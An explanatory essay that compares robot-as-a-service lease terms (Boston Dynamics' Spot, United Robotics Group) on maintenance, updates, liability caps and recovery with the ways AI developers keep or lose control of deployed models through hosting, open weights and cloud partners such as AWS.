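# Robot service contracts as a model for keeping AI developers responsible for deployed systems

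## Robots and AI models supplied as a service

In a robot-as-a-service arrangement, a company (the provider) supplies a robot to a business or public body (the customer) for a recurring fee, usually with maintenance and software, and keeps ownership of the machine. Robots that move goods around warehouses and similar sites are the largest group of professional service robots, with 117,500 sold in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most of these machines were still supplied through ordinary sales worldwide, but robot-as-a-service had become the dominant business model in the United States. The whole robot-as-a-service fleet is small so far. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put it at a little over 24,500 units worldwide in 2024, up 31 per cent in a year.

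AI developers, the companies that train models and supply them or access to them, often use similar commercial terms. They charge for use and keep the model itself. Many robot providers owe customers repairs, updates, monitoring and replacement for the length of the contract. A similar contract might require an AI developer to maintain a deployed model and withdraw it if it proves unsafe. The obvious difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a robot, is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

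### Buying, leasing and subscribing

A warehouse operator that wants fifty wheeled robots to carry bins from the shelves to the packing tables can buy them. It must then pay for repairs, manage the software contracts and decide what to do with the robots when better ones come out.

Ownership of a robot can also go to a finance company. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts private-law rules for states to adopt, defines a lease in its *Model Law on Leasing* (2008) as a transaction that lets one party hold and use another's asset for a fixed period in exchange for rent. The World Bank describes this as separating legal ownership from economic use. In a finance lease, the operator chooses the robot and its manufacturer, and the finance company buys the robot and rents it to the operator. New York State Senate's *Definitions and Index of Definitions*, a section of the state's commercial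 code, limits the term to leases in which the lessor does not select, manufacture or supply the goods. FindLaw's *UCC Article 2A* explains that such a lessor is in the position of a bank making a secured loan. If a robot breaks, the operator typically cannot make the lessor repair it and must keep paying rent, which American lawyers call "hell or high water" protection. The operator has to take its complaint to the manufacturer.

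Under robot-as-a-service (RaaS), the operator pays for the work the robots do, and the provider must keep them working. According to Oitzman's *What is a Robotic Service Provider?* (2022), the contract includes programming, maintenance and upgrades, and centres on a service level agreement that sets how well the whole system must perform. To meet that agreement, the provider needs an internet connection to each robot so its staff can check performance, adjust settings and change software. It also needs people on call to troubleshoot and a field team that can reach the site quickly to fix physical faults. Without those services, the contract is an ordinary operating lease, as Industry Today (2021) points out in the title *Without the Services, RaaS is Just an Operating Lease*.

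New York's code defines a "hybrid lease" as a single transaction that combines a lease of goods with services, a sale of other goods, or a licence of other property such as software. Most robot-as-a-service contracts probably fit this definition. But if the provider runs the robots itself and sells the operator only completed picks, the contract may not be a lease at all, since the operator never gets possession of the robots.

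The logistics company GXO has an agreement under which it could take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid robots into its warehouses as a service over four years, provided that trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Customers subscribe mainly to avoid a large upfront cost. Biba's *What Is Robotics as a Service (RaaS)?* cites a 2021 estimate that setting up a warehouse with 50 to 100 robots could cost $2 million to $4 million, which a subscription spreads over years. Renting also helps with seasonal demand. The head of Caja Robotics, a warehouse-robot company, told Biba that a warehouse's peak activity can be three or four times the average, so even firms that own robots rent extra ones for the holidays. When a rented robot becomes outdated, the provider is left with it instead of the customer. Providers get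 steadier revenue and earn more over the robot's whole life. They can also improve robots already in use by pushing updates to customers' fleets, as *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) notes in its survey of robots during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, a customer's cumulative fees may exceed the purchase price, and Brad Porter, the founder of Collaborative Robotics, told Biba that a rich company sure of its equipment would rather buy.

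### What an AI developer supplies

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After that, the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further. The OECD article *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes the weights as encoding what the system has learned and determining how it turns an input into an answer.

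To run a model, someone loads its weights into the memory of suitable chips, which use them to calculate a response to a request encoded as numbers. The calculation does not wear out the weights, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. With enough hardware, the same file can serve a million users. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that weights are information, which people can inspect, copy and share, but also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let customers use the tool without giving them the information. A robot maker cannot do the same, because a robot has to be in the customer's warehouse to be useful there.

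Developers supply models in three ways, which differ in who ends up holding the file.

With hosted access, the customer sends requests to a model running on machines the developer manages and receives its answers. Customers usually connect through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Shevlane compares an API to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests, close an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes closed developers as keeping the weights behind an API and billing per unit of use, at a markup over the cost of running the model.

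A customer-held copy is a set of weights on machines that the customer or its contractor manages. It comes with restrictive terms, which might forbid the customer to share the weights, retrain them or use them for certain purposes. Shevlane points out that a developer can also build restrictions into software that runs on other people's hardware, and disguise how it works to discourage tampering. But he thinks hosted access, where the user has no local copy to modify, is much better suited to such controls.

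Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download, usually under a licence. The OECD article treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer may release weights with little documentation or behind a gated licence. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them. Shevlane explains that someone who shares information cannot later revoke it, and that recipients can pass it to people the donor never chose. Recipients can also retrain the model until the original restrictions are gone. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

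### One machine and many copies

A company that leases out robots can count them, send an engineer to inspect each one in person, and get them back at the end of the term, after which the customer no longer has them. UNIDROIT's model law obliges the customer to return the leased asset and gives the lessor the right to take possession of it.

A developer that supplies a customer-held copy of a model has only the rights that the law and the contract give it in a file. Demanding the file back achieves little, because the developer never lost its own copy. It wants the customer's copies deleted, including backups, copies on a contractor's servers and retrained versions under another name. It cannot count these copies by visiting the site, so it has to rely on the customer's word, an audit or a technical lock that it built in beforehand.

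A developer that hosts its model can end a customer's access remotely, and the customer has nothing to return. This makes a hosted model easier to withdraw than a leased robot, which the customer might fail to return. The comparison with robot leasing therefore weakens mainly when the weights have left the developer's machines.

Leasing law can sometimes cover software. When government experts were drafting the UNIDROIT text, two states asked whether it excluded leases of software and other intellectual property. The committee agreed that such property could qualify as an asset that can be leased, according to UNIDROIT's *Summary Report* (2008). New York's statute is narrower. It covers goods, which it defines as movable things, and excludes "general intangibles", so a file of weights supplied on its own would probably fall outside it. The same file inside a leased robot could be covered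 as part of a hybrid lease. For most AI contracts, then, a drafter would be using the lease as a template and would have to write out the terms that leasing law supplies by default for a machine.

Nobody appears to have proposed robot leasing as a template for AI developers, and the comparison is best treated as a hypothesis. The nearest published argument concerns the robots themselves. In *Reclaiming Feudalism for the Technological Era*, Kreiczer-Levy (2023) argues that traditional property law handles AI-capable goods badly and that a new framework is needed to balance the manufacturer's control against the user's rights. She proposes two models, "connection" and "competition". Her subject is personal property that continues to depend on its maker. This overlaps with the problem of a deployed AI model but does not cover the copying of such models.

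### Title, control and responsibility

People who say that a supplier "keeps" a system may mean that it keeps title, control or responsibility. Retained title is a contract term under which the supplier stays the legal owner of what the customer uses. Retained control is the practical ability to see, change, restrict, replace or stop the system after delivery. Responsibility is what the supplier owes, whether that is work on the system or money when the system does harm. In a good robot-as-a-service contract one company has all three, but a supplier can have some without the others.

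The finance lessor is the clearest case of an owner that is not liable for harm its robots cause. Article 9 of the UNIDROIT model law provides that a finance lessor, acting as lessor and as owner within the limits of the transaction, is not liable to the customer or to third parties for death, injury or damage that the asset causes. Other lessors do not have this protection. They bear the risk that the asset is lost, and if they regularly deal in assets of that kind, they also warrant that it is fit for ordinary use. The law treats the two kinds of lessor differently, even though both hold title, because the finance lessor only paid for the machine and did not supply it.

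An ordinary lease does not by default make the owner look after the asset. Under the model law, the customer must take proper care of it and keep it in the condition in which it arrived, allowing for fair wear and tear. The law firm Stephens Scown advises that a robot provider that retains the hardware typically remains responsible for maintenance, performance and replacement. This describes the market fairly, but those duties come from the service promises in the contract. The ownership clause obliges the provider to do the least, so an AI developer that copied only that clause from a robot lease would not take on those duties.

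One company can even own the robots while another maintains them. Some of the third-party service firms that Oitzman describes buy the robots and own the fleet, so the manufacturer can stick to manufacturing. Global Robotics Services, one of these firms, handled the financing contracts for customers of Tompkins Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, while Tompkins did all the service and support.

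A manufacturer can also sell a connected machine outright, giving up title, and still change how it behaves. Marinotti argues in *Defragging Ownership* that such sales no longer end the relationship between buyer and seller, because manufacturers use their hold over purchased goods to extract more revenue, collect data and exercise remote control.

A concern with AI is that developers may hold strong rights over their systems but have weak duties. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the computer industry as pursuing ownership without liability, strengthening its property rights while avoiding responsibility for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her description to machine learning and adds that strong property rights can block the scrutiny outsiders need to hold a developer to account. Norhashim (2026), in *Responsibility for AI*, a report of a roundtable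 in Singapore, observes that developers may seek to protect their intellectual property and limit their liability for how customers use a model, while the businesses that deploy models try to limit their own responsibility. A developer that hosts its model can own the weights and run every request on its own machines while promising the customer very little.

The reverse also happens when a developer promises repairs it can't ensure, which is worse for anyone relying on the promise. For example, a developer might promise to repair every copy of a model whose weights it has published. It could quickly release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and the people most likely to misuse the old version have the least reason to install the new one.

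## What a robot lease requires of the owner and of the customer

Boston Dynamics, an American company, makes Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects equipment at industrial sites, and leases it under the standard *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). United Robotics Group, a German company, supplies robots under its own *Lease and Service Conditions* (2024), which cover the robots and related services. A signed quote prevails over United Robotics Group's standard conditions (clause 1.1), and the parties to a Spot lease can amend it in writing (clause 19.6), so a large customer may get better terms than the published ones.

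Both companies keep title to their robots for the whole term. They differ most on upkeep, since Spot's customer must maintain the robot, while United Robotics Group maintains its robots itself. The table gives the main terms, with clause numbers in brackets.

| Term | Boston Dynamics, Spot lease, version 1.16 (December 2025) | United Robotics Group, conditions of October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Stays with Boston Dynamics (2.2), which also normally owns any part fitted to the robot (9.3) | Stays with United Robotics Group (9.1) |
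| Maintenance | Customer's duty, on the schedule in the order or user guide (7.1) | Owner's duty (6.1), with no reduction in the fee during downtime (6.2) |
| Repair | Only by Boston Dynamics or an affiliate it has approved (7.1); the warranty covers defects (4.1.2) | Only by the owner or its contractors (6.6); owner pays for defects (6.4), customer pays for damage that it or outsiders cause (6.5) |
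| Updates | No clause | Owner may update or change the robot without consent (7.1); no fee during the work (7.2) |
| Inspection | In business hours, on ten days' written notice (7.9) | Access for maintenance, repairs and updates (6.2, 6.6, 7.2) |
| Log data | Owner may use it indefinitely for support and product improvement (15) | Only for the agreed services, though the owner may use what it learns to improve its products (15.4) |
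| Total loss | Customer pays the replacement value and gets another robot (5.1) | Contract ends for that robot; owner need not replace it (2.4) |
| Permitted uses | Trained users following the user guide (8.1); no weapons, intimidation, illegal or ultra-hazardous use, or unstructured home use (8.2) | Only the agreed application (4.2), in the agreed place (2.3.2), with trained staff (4.4) |
| Recovery of the robot | Owner may repossess it after a customer's default (11.4) | Customer must return it when the contract ends (2.6, 8.3) |
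| Insurance | Customer must insure the robot and carry liability cover (5.2) | No clause |
| Indemnity | Owner covers harm to outsiders caused "exclusively by Defects" (12.1); customer covers other harm from its use (12.2) | Where both are liable to an outsider, customer indemnifies owner unless the harm is attributable to the owner (10.6) |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the previous twelve months (13.2) | No fixed sum; limits depend on fault and type of loss (10.3 to 10.5) |

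### Who keeps the robot working

Under the Spot lease, Boston Dynamics gives the customer a warranty, lasting as long as the lease, that the robot will be free of defects that materially affect how it works. If the customer reports a defect, Boston Dynamics chooses whether to repair or replace the robot. If it cannot do either within thirty days, either side may end the lease, and the customer then gets back any rent it paid in advance for the unused time. The customer has no other remedy. It gets no compensation for lost production and must keep paying rent while the robot is broken (4.1.4).

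The owner therefore acts when someone complains. The customer is responsible for all routine care and must keep the robot in good working order or pay for the consequences (8.3). But only Boston Dynamics and its approved affiliates may repair the robot (7.1), and Boston Dynamics need not carry out repairs that the warranty does not cover (9.2). If a forklift hits the robot, the customer must get it repaired, but only Boston Dynamics can authorise the work, and it may refuse or set whatever price it likes. A customer negotiating this lease should at least ask that Boston Dynamics be required to accept such repairs at a published rate.

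United Robotics Group takes on much more. Clause 6.1 defines maintenance as everything needed to keep the robot in its agreed condition, prevent damage and put right the effects of wear, ageing and weather. The company must fix defects "without undue delay" and at its own expense, unless the customer or an outsider mishandled the robot. The standard conditions don't set a number of days for repairs or guarantee a level of uptime, so a customer that needs either must have it written into the quote.

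The customer keeps paying the full fee while the robot is out of service for maintenance. The customer must also provide the internet connection (5.1), and a failure of the data link releases United Robotics Group from its service obligations (5.7).

Clause 5.3 is also a problem because it makes the customer responsible for keeping the robot and its system software in a "technically faultless, maintained condition". Read literally, this gives the customer the job that clause 6.1 gives the owner. The clause appears in a list of ways the customer must cooperate, and it probably means only that the customer should look after the robot and leave the software alone. Still, an owner facing a claim over a badly maintained robot would probably cite it. A drafter who borrows these conditions should delete the phrase or make it subject to clause 6.1.

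*Legal Considerations for Robots-as-a-Service (RaaS) in Warehousing* (Collins, 2025), by the chief legal officer of Locus Robotics, describes how the company leases robots to warehouses. Customers commit to at least three years and pay in advance. The subscription includes maintenance, support, software updates and patches, and Locus sets itself targets for uptime and for how quickly it responds to and resolves reported faults. Customers return robots that can't be repaired on site. Locus supplies the parts that wear out, such as wheels, casters and batteries, and trains the customer's technicians to fit them. The customer also provides smooth floors, power for the charging stations and a dedicated internet line.

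This division seems sensible, since someone already in the building can change a wheel, while patching software is a job for the company that wrote it. However, Collins describes the uptime and response times as targets and mentions no refund or credit for missing them. A customer who has paid three years in advance also can't withhold fees when the company misses them.

The maintenance included in a robot lease can depend on which plan the customer has bought. RobotLAB, an American supplier, lists maintenance and technical support as part of the subscription in its *Terms and Conditions*, but a later clause makes the coverage depend on which of four plans, from Basic to Platinum, the customer has chosen. The plan determines response times, preventive maintenance and whether the customer can swap a broken robot for a working one.

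### What the owner can change and see

United Robotics Group may make any update or change to a robot that it considers necessary without the customer's consent. It can't raise the fee for this unless the customer asked for the change. The customer pays nothing for the time the work takes, but does have to pay for time spent on maintenance. United Robotics Group defines maintenance broadly enough to include measures that prevent damage, so a software patch that idles a robot for a day could count as an update or as maintenance, and the two sides would disagree about who pays for that day. A contract can avoid this by stating which category security and safety patches belong to.

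Clause 7.1 gives United Robotics Group the right to update its robots but does not require it to do so. Under this clause, the company could learn of a dangerous software fault and leave the old version running. The maintenance clause might require it to act, but only if the fault means the robot is no longer in its agreed condition.

The conditions do require United Robotics Group to make reasonable efforts to comply when a regulator issues new rules for the robots (clause 7.3), and the parties agree a fee increase to pay for the development. The company may refuse if compliance proves impossible or disproportionately expensive. The customer then has two weeks from the written refusal to terminate, but the termination cannot take effect before the new rules do. If the rules force the robot to stand idle, the customer must keep paying for it.

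The Spot lease has no clause on updates. *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), a technical paper from Boston Dynamics, describes how they work as of software release 4.0. Boston Dynamics signs each release with a cryptographic key that only it holds. The robot checks the signature before it installs the release, and checks its software again whenever it starts up. If someone has altered the software, the robot stops working. So only Boston Dynamics can write operating software for Spot, but the customer's administrator always chooses when to install a new release.

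At that time the customer had to load each release by hand. Boston Dynamics added over-the-air robot updates in Orbit 5.0, the May 2025 release of its fleet-management software, according to The Robot Report's *Orbit 5.0 adds features to Boston Dynamics' Spot quadruped robot* (2025). The customer still sends the updates, and can assemble several bundles of software in Orbit and send one to any number of robots at once, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections*. This makes a safety fix much easier to install across a fleet, but Boston Dynamics still depends on the customer to install it.

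Boston Dynamics also needs the customer's cooperation to service a robot remotely. It logs in only during a support incident, after giving notice and getting consent. The customer can block the connection at other times without affecting the robot, or run Spot on a network with no outside link.

The company does have an express right to disable a Spot it has sold. Clause 11.1 of the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), version 1.24, which carries the same date as the lease, ends the software licence automatically if a buyer uses the robot as a weapon or for an illegal purpose. Boston Dynamics may then switch off some or all of the robot's functions. The lease has no equivalent, so on paper the company has a stronger remote power over robots it has sold than over those it still owns. Presumably it thought repossession would be enough for a robot it owns. It is hard to see how the company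 could use its power to disable a robot that the customer keeps offline.

Boston Dynamics also has less practical control over log data than the lease gives it on paper. Clause 15 allows the company to use a robot's performance data "in perpetuity", but what it receives depends largely on the customer's settings, according to the *Spot Privacy Notice*. Service logs, which contain detailed sensor data and sometimes images, go to the company only if the customer sends them or has agreed to send them automatically. Performance metrics, including hours of operation, falls, collisions and faults, are sent to the company whenever the robot, its control tablet or Orbit is online, but a customer with the current Enterprise model can turn them off. Only the discontinued Explorer model has to send them.

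A safety team would want to watch counts of falls and collisions. To monitor its fleet for danger, an owner would need the lease to require customers to leave these metrics on, and customers would want a promise that someone reads them. The Spot lease contains neither term. The right to inspect the robot in person on ten days' notice helps an owner check on its property, but it is too slow for an urgent fault.

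### Loss, insurance and getting the robot back

Suppose a leased Spot falls from a loading dock and is beyond repair. Unless a defect covered by the warranty caused the fall, the customer must pay Boston Dynamics the robot's replacement value, less any insurance money Boston Dynamics has received, plus any rent already due. Boston Dynamics ships another robot within seven days of receiving the wreck and the payment. The lease continues, and the new robot presumably also belongs to Boston Dynamics, so the customer has in effect paid for a robot it does not own. The clause does not specify what happens if the robot is stolen and the customer has no wreck to return.

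If a United Robotics Group robot is destroyed, its contract ends at once, and the company has no duty to repair or replace it. A customer that was not to blame seems not to have to pay for the machine, since the conditions charge customers for damage attributable to them or to outsiders (6.5). But the customer may be left without a robot during its busiest season. Neither contract gives a blameless customer a free replacement for a robot destroyed in an accident, though many people would expect one from something sold "as a service".

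The Spot lease requires the customer to insure the robot and to carry general liability cover for injury, death and damage to other people's property. United Robotics Group does not require any insurance, but its customers would be unwise to go without it, because they may have to indemnify the company (pay its losses) if outsiders bring claims for injuries.

Both owners restrict what the customer may do with the robot, and can end the contract if the customer breaks the rules. Boston Dynamics goes into more detail, and requires American police forces and other public safety customers to publish, before delivery, a policy on their use of Spot that covers privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons. Buyers of the robot accept the same duty in clause 8.5 of the sale terms, so a supplier evidently doesn't need to own a robot to impose rules on its use.

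As the robot's owner, Boston Dynamics may repossess it wherever it finds it if the customer defaults, "with or without legal process". Defaults include thirty days' unpaid rent, an attempt to sublet the robot, and credible information that the customer intends to break the law or a material term of the lease. The drafting is untidy, because clause 11 begins by requiring ten days' written notice of any remedy but clause 11.4 allows repossession without notice. Boston Dynamics may also claim all the rent for the rest of the term and the replacement value of the robot (11.3). If Boston Dynamics defaults, the customer may cancel and recover its unused prepaid rent once it has returned the robots.

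Either side may end United Robotics Group's contract immediately for good cause. The company has good cause if the customer uses the robot in a way the contract forbids or moves it without written consent. A customer that returns the robot late owes the normal fee plus 25 per cent (8.4).

These powers protect the owner's property and income. Neither contract requires the owner to recall a robot it finds to be unsafe, or to lend the customer another while it investigates. This is probably the most serious omission in both contracts as a model for keeping a supplier responsible for safety.

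### A bystander's claim for $400,000

A leased Spot falls on the stairs in a factory and injures a visitor standing nearby. The customer rents only this robot and has paid $30,000 in rent over the past twelve months. A court orders the customer to pay the visitor $400,000, and the customer asks Boston Dynamics to cover it.

Under the indemnity in clause 12.1 of the lease, Boston Dynamics will defend the customer and pay outsiders' injury claims, but "solely to the extent" that defects in the robot were the exclusive cause. It will not pay to the extent that the customer was negligent or used the robot outside the user guide. If the customer can prove that a faulty joint was the only cause, the indemnity applies to the whole $400,000.

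The liability cap in clause 13.2 limits what one party can recover from the other to what the customer paid Boston Dynamics in the twelve months before the accident. The cap applies to "any lawsuit, claim, warranty or indemnity", so it limits the company's promise in clause 12.1. Boston Dynamics therefore owes the customer $30,000, and the customer or its insurer must pay the other $370,000.

If the rent is due monthly and the accident happens after four payments, the cap is only $10,000 and the customer's share rises to $390,000. A customer with more robots is better protected, because the cap is based on everything it has paid, but at the same rent it would need fourteen robots for the cap to exceed the claim. A customer with a single new robot has the least protection and may also have the least experience running one.

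Suppose the joint was faulty but the customer had also left open a gate that should have kept visitors off the stairs, and a court puts 60 per cent of the blame on the defect. The words "to the extent" suggest that Boston Dynamics should cover 60 per cent, or $240,000, but "exclusively" suggests that it should cover nothing, because the defect was not the only cause. At this rent the argument is worth at most $30,000 to the customer, because the cap reduces the $240,000 to that figure.

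The cap does not limit what the visitor can recover from Boston Dynamics if she sues it directly. It covers only the company's "total liability to you", meaning the customer. Clause 13.1 is written to also exclude indirect damages owed to "any third party", but a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. The visitor never signed the lease, received nothing in return for giving up her rights, and may not have known that the robot was rented.

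Massachusetts law governs the Spot lease. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-216*, a lessor cannot defend a claim for negligence or breach of warranty by arguing that the injured person had no contract with it, if the lessor might reasonably have expected the goods to affect that person. The lessor cannot exclude or limit this rule. The visitor still has to prove her case, and a lessor's legal liability to a stranger is a separate question from what the lease provides.

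The state's highest court reached a similar result for a sale in *Ferragamo v. Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority*, in an opinion by Abrams (1985). The case concerned the death of Michael Ferragamo, who spent three weeks dismantling old trolley cars that his brother had bought from Boston's transit authority. The authority had sold the cars "as is", a phrase sellers use to disclaim any promise about quality. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, that disclaimer did not bind an employee of the buyer who was injured by a defect. RobotLAB's customers sign a release that purports to cover injuries to their own employees and clients, even where RobotLAB was negligent. The release would presumably face the same problem in Massachusetts, although RobotLAB has chosen Texas law for its contract.

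Businesses can still agree on which of them finally pays. For sales, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316A* makes limits on implied warranties unenforceable where someone has been injured, but lets a seller and a business buyer allocate the loss between themselves. The visitor could therefore collect $400,000 from Boston Dynamics, and whether the company could then recover the money from its customer would depend on the lease.

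If the faulty joint was the only cause, Boston Dynamics probably could not make the customer indemnify it, because clause 12.2 applies only to the extent that clause 12.1 does not cover the injury. Boston Dynamics would then bear the full $400,000, compared with $30,000 if the visitor had sued the customer instead. A court might reduce this difference by other means, but a drafter shouldn't rely on that.

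The open gate matters much more in a direct claim. If any contribution by the customer takes the accident outside clause 12.1, the customer has to reimburse Boston Dynamics, except to the extent that the company's negligence or misconduct was to blame. A robot can be defective without anyone being negligent, and the customer could then owe close to $400,000. No cap applies, because clause 13.2 limits only what Boston Dynamics owes. Clause 13.3 also removes the bar on indirect damages if the customer breaks the rules on use, reverse engineering or software.

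Buying the robot would have given the customer a higher cap. Clause 9.1 of the sale terms contains the same "exclusively by Defects" indemnity, but a buyer's cap is never lower than the price it paid for that robot. Spot cost just under $75,000 when it first went on general sale, according to The Star's *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US* (2020), so a buyer at that price could recover at least that much towards the claim. A lessee that had paid $90,000 over three years could recover only the last year's $30,000.

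The lessee does have a longer warranty, which runs for the whole lease. A buyer gets twelve months, or ninety days on parts that wear out, unless it pays for a service plan. The sale terms also state that Spot may fall because of its surroundings and that such falls are not defects. The lease omits that sentence, which might help a lessee whose robot has fallen on someone. Overall, Boston Dynamics accepts a longer duty to repair the robots it owns but could owe less when they hurt people.

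United Robotics Group's conditions would divide the visitor's claim according to fault. If the owner and the customer were both liable to her, clause 10.6 would make the customer indemnify the owner unless the harm was attributable to the owner under the rest of clause 10. Clause 10 leaves the owner liable, without a cap, for injuries caused by a culpable breach of its duties. If the owner's technician had botched a repair to the joint, the owner would probably bear its liability to the visitor in full. If nobody working for the owner was at fault, the customer would probably pay. Clause 10.1 also excludes the owner's no-fault liability to the customer for defects that existed when the contract began. A customer mainly worried about serious injury through the owner's carelessness is better off with these terms than with the Spot lease, though it has to prove the carelessness.

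### A checklist for judging a lease

The questions below test how much responsibility a lease leaves with the owner. Some draw on the law firm Morgan Lewis' list for warehouse contracts, *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements*. If the lease makes the customer maintain the robot, replace it after an accident and pay most injury claims, the owner has passed responsibility for the robot to the customer while still owning it.

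1. Who must maintain the robot? Look for a duty on the owner to act without waiting for a complaint, and check that no other clause returns the job to the customer.

2. If only the owner may repair the robot, must it accept every repair? An exclusive right to do the work should come with a deadline and a price.

3. Must the owner issue safety updates, or is it merely allowed to? The contract should also settle who installs them, how quickly, and who pays while the robot is idle.

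4. Does anyone have to read the monitoring data? A right to collect logs protects nobody unless the owner must review them and respond to what it finds. The customer must also agree to keep sending them.

5. What does the owner lose when the robot stops working? An uptime target without a refund or credit is a statement of intent. Morgan Lewis also advises asking whether a software failure or cloud outage counts as force majeure, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from performing. If it does, the owner may be excused for the failures that it is best placed to prevent.

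6. Who provides another robot after a total loss, and who pays for it? The answer should distinguish between the customer's carelessness, a defect, and an accident that was nobody's fault.

7. Must the owner withdraw a robot that it knows to be unsafe? A power to repossess for unpaid rent does not cover this. The clause should name who can order the withdrawal and give the customer a replacement or an end to the fee.

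8. Who pays when a defect and a customer's mistake together injure someone? "Exclusively" lets an owner argue that a small mistake by the customer cancels its whole indemnity. Stephens Scown recommends matching liability to whoever controls each element of the system, including the hardware, software and data. An agreed way of dividing the loss would do this better than an all-or-nothing test.

9. How does the cap compare with a plausible injury claim? Work through one example in dollars, as above, using the rent actually paid by the date of the accident. Check whether the cap protects both sides, and whether injury claims fall outside it or have a higher limit of their own.

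10. Does the company that holds title also do the work? RobotLAB normally owns the robots it supplies, but a financing agreement with its partner, Ascentium Capital, can provide otherwise. The customer should then find out which company owes it repairs, and whether it must go on paying the finance company if those repairs never come.

11. What happens when the contract ends? The customer may need its data, a transition period and help moving to another supplier. An owner that can remove the robot without providing any of these has kept a good deal of power over a customer that depends on it.

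## How much control a developer keeps over a deployed model

After delivering a robot, its owner may want to see how the customer uses it, change it, restrict its use, replace it, stop it or recover it. Boston Dynamics needs the customer's cooperation for several of these with a leased Spot, but it can repossess the robot if the customer doesn't cooperate. To recover an AI model as completely, a developer would have to make sure no working copy remained outside its control.

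These are practical abilities, and a court deciding who is liable may define control differently. How many of these abilities a developer keeps depends mostly on who operates the computers that run the model.

### Structured access and the case for hosting

The argument for hosting goes back to Shevlane, whose 2022 chapter introduced the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system only through interactions the developer controls. At the time, AI researchers were debating which models, code and papers to publish. Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor way to control a technology with many uses, because anyone who knows enough to use it can use it for any purpose.

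His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built at Microsoft. The researchers worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into its own procedures. For example, it could prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis by vetting customers rather than removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own version of it.

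Hosting helps a developer most in controlling modification, because the customer has no model file to retrain. Shevlane's early example of hosting was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case.

Shevlane preferred hosting but accepted that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy because they can't count on a good connection. Researchers had already tried to make such copies hard to alter. A 2019 method called MimosaNet added weights that didn't affect the model's performance until someone changed them, and then performance collapsed.

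*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five ways a developer could use its control over a model that proved dangerous after release. The developer could block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, ban certain uses, or shut the model down.

In one of their fictional cases, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users then build automated agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. This is much milder than a shutdown, and a company would probably do it sooner.

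O'Brien and colleagues addressed models that customers use through an interface such as an API. They considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. They advised developers to keep control over access and to be careful when a partner company can access the weights. That advice matters more now because developers often rely on other companies to run their models.

### Who runs the models in 2026

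The leading developers still keep the weights of their strongest models away from customers. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models through two main services on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the service of that name and relies on AWS for computers, sign-in and billing. New models usually arrive there on the same day as on Anthropic's own API. AWS operates the other service, Amazon Bedrock, where it manages usage limits, processes customers' data and decides when new features appear.

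Model providers can't access the accounts in which AWS has deployed their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On that description, Anthropic can't log in to Bedrock to alter or delete its own model and has to ask AWS to do it.

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic cited a US government directive on export controls. The other Claude models kept running, and Fable 5 later returned. So a developer can get a model withdrawn from every customer of another company's cloud. But AWS had its own reasons to comply with a government directive. A harder test would be a fault that the developer considered serious but the cloud company, with paying customers to serve, did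 not.

During the year, Anthropic came to see less of how customers use its models on Bedrock. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 at launch had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. By November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS was storing all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 itself for up to 30 days and not sharing it with Anthropic. AWS runs automated checks on the traffic and may have its own staff review what the checks flag. Some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

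Anthropic still sets rules for this monitoring, and applies its retention policies to the models they cover wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds. A newer programme will let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Automated review could catch known kinds of abuse without Anthropic's staff reading anyone's prompts, but it is probably less useful for finding faults nobody has thought to look for.

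Cloud companies have also started to put their computers in customers' buildings. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres for the first time, through a product called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. AWS offers OpenAI's models in the same way.

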